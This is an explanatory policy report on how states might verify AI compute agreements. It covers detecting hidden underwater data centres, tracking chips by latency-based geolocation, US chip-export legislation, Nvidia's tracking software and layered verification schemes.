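When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run with 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half-hour. Existing underwater data centres are sealed, so technicians cannot replace a failed part until a ship raises the capsule. A state could install many spare parts, but the run would still be slow and expensive.

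The chance of detection would depend heavily on when monitoring began. Moving water would usually disperse a working site's heat before satellites could see it. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, and the site's transformers could sound like a wind farm. Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that such a site would need. Satellites can track these ships. A clean record of their movements would be useful evidence that no new site had been built, but it would not show whether a state had finished one before monitoring began.

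These detection estimates are rough calculations, and nobody has tested them by trying to find a hidden underwater data centre. Teague and colleagues consider the sea an unlikely choice anyway, because a state could more easily use a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for buildings. They argue that a state that can get 5,000 chips can probably hide the site that holds them. More than 80 per cent of the power that data centres used at the time went to non-AI work, so inspecting every large data centre would waste time and intrude on sensitive government computers. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories, where inspectors could record them before anyone could hide them.

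The main weakness of this plan is that recording new chips would not show where the millions already in use are. A country joining an agreement would have to declare its existing chips, and inspectors would have to determine whether the declaration was complete, which nuclear inspectors failed to do in Iraq before 1991. The problem should shrink as old chips fail or become too slow to matter, but Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centres.

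The United States is close to requiring by law that exported AI chips be tracked. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which covered a House committee's approval of the bill in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senior lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

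The value of a clean result under this law would depend on the method the department accepted. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chips. Sworn statements alone would be as weak as unchecked nil returns, since a smuggler can lie. Inspections are better, but auditors in the alleged Super Micro scheme counted replicas, which could not have sent a signal if they did not work.

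### What a chip's signal can prove

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's answer reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the server's message, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres. The chip must then be within about 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is nearly four times as far away. The chip identifies itself with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, because someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

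A smuggled chip might also never respond to location checks. Suppose a company ships 10,000 chips to Malaysia, and a year later 9,400 respond from there and none from China. The company could truthfully announce that it had located no chips in China, but the other 600 might be broken, still in their boxes, or running in China without a connection to the tracking servers. The share of chips that respond is therefore more informative than the number located in China. If an inspector visited, chose 60 of the 600 at random, and found them all in Malaysia, she could be fairly confident that fewer than about 30 of the 600 were missing.

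Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already do part of this. In late November 2026 the company said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the software to report what chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery. No other method in this section has been used on as much working equipment, but 100,000 chips is only about 0.5% of the world's advanced AI chips. Customers who adopted the software before Nvidia required it may also have had the least to hide. Nvidia has published no test of how often the software would detect a diverted chip.

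The chip industry has been less confident in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing. Both claims could be true, since engineers may know how to build a tracking system without knowing whether it would withstand a determined smuggler.

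Objections about privacy and cost are easier to answer. A signal only has to reveal the general area where a chip is, while inspectors would have to enter the building, count the chips and perhaps install cameras. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found that signals were also the cheapest of the three methods, according to Infobae. Costs and intrusion would grow quickly if an agreement extended tracking to smaller collections of chips, gaming computers or military sites.

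Nvidia also questioned the need for tracking. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, but that comparison leaves out smuggling that went undetected. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing capacity, which tries to include undetected smuggling, is roughly a third of China's total.

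The Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to propose requiring advanced chips to confirm a licence before they can operate. A smuggler could then no longer avoid detection just by keeping a chip from communicating, because the chip would not run. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down a customer's computers, so customers would need strong protection against mistakes and abuse.

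### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. Some layers are much closer to ready than others.

| Layer | What it would use | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A chip's own record of its work | Some features are common, but they are not yet secure enough for this purpose |
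| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Mostly designs |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Real chips in experiments, whole data centres only in simulation |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Long used in other fields |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Long used in other fields |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Long used by governments, with little public evidence of success rates |

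Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have improved them and tested them against attacks. They also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and recommend limiting it to operations that use thousands of chips for months.

Whistleblower schemes need no new technology. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The House of Representatives still had to approve it.

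The benefit of adding a layer depends on whether it can detect violations that the others miss. In the earlier example, half of violators used a site without a meter, and a clean day lowered the probability of a breach from 10 per cent to about 6. Even a perfect network tap at the monitored site could not lower that probability below 5.3 per cent. If nobody came forward, a whistleblower scheme with an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation at either kind of site would lower it to about 3 per cent.

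The chance of exposure could be well below 50 per cent for a small hidden site with a few loyal staff. Existing proposals also focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two included no measure for finding hidden chips, and only five included protection for whistleblowers.
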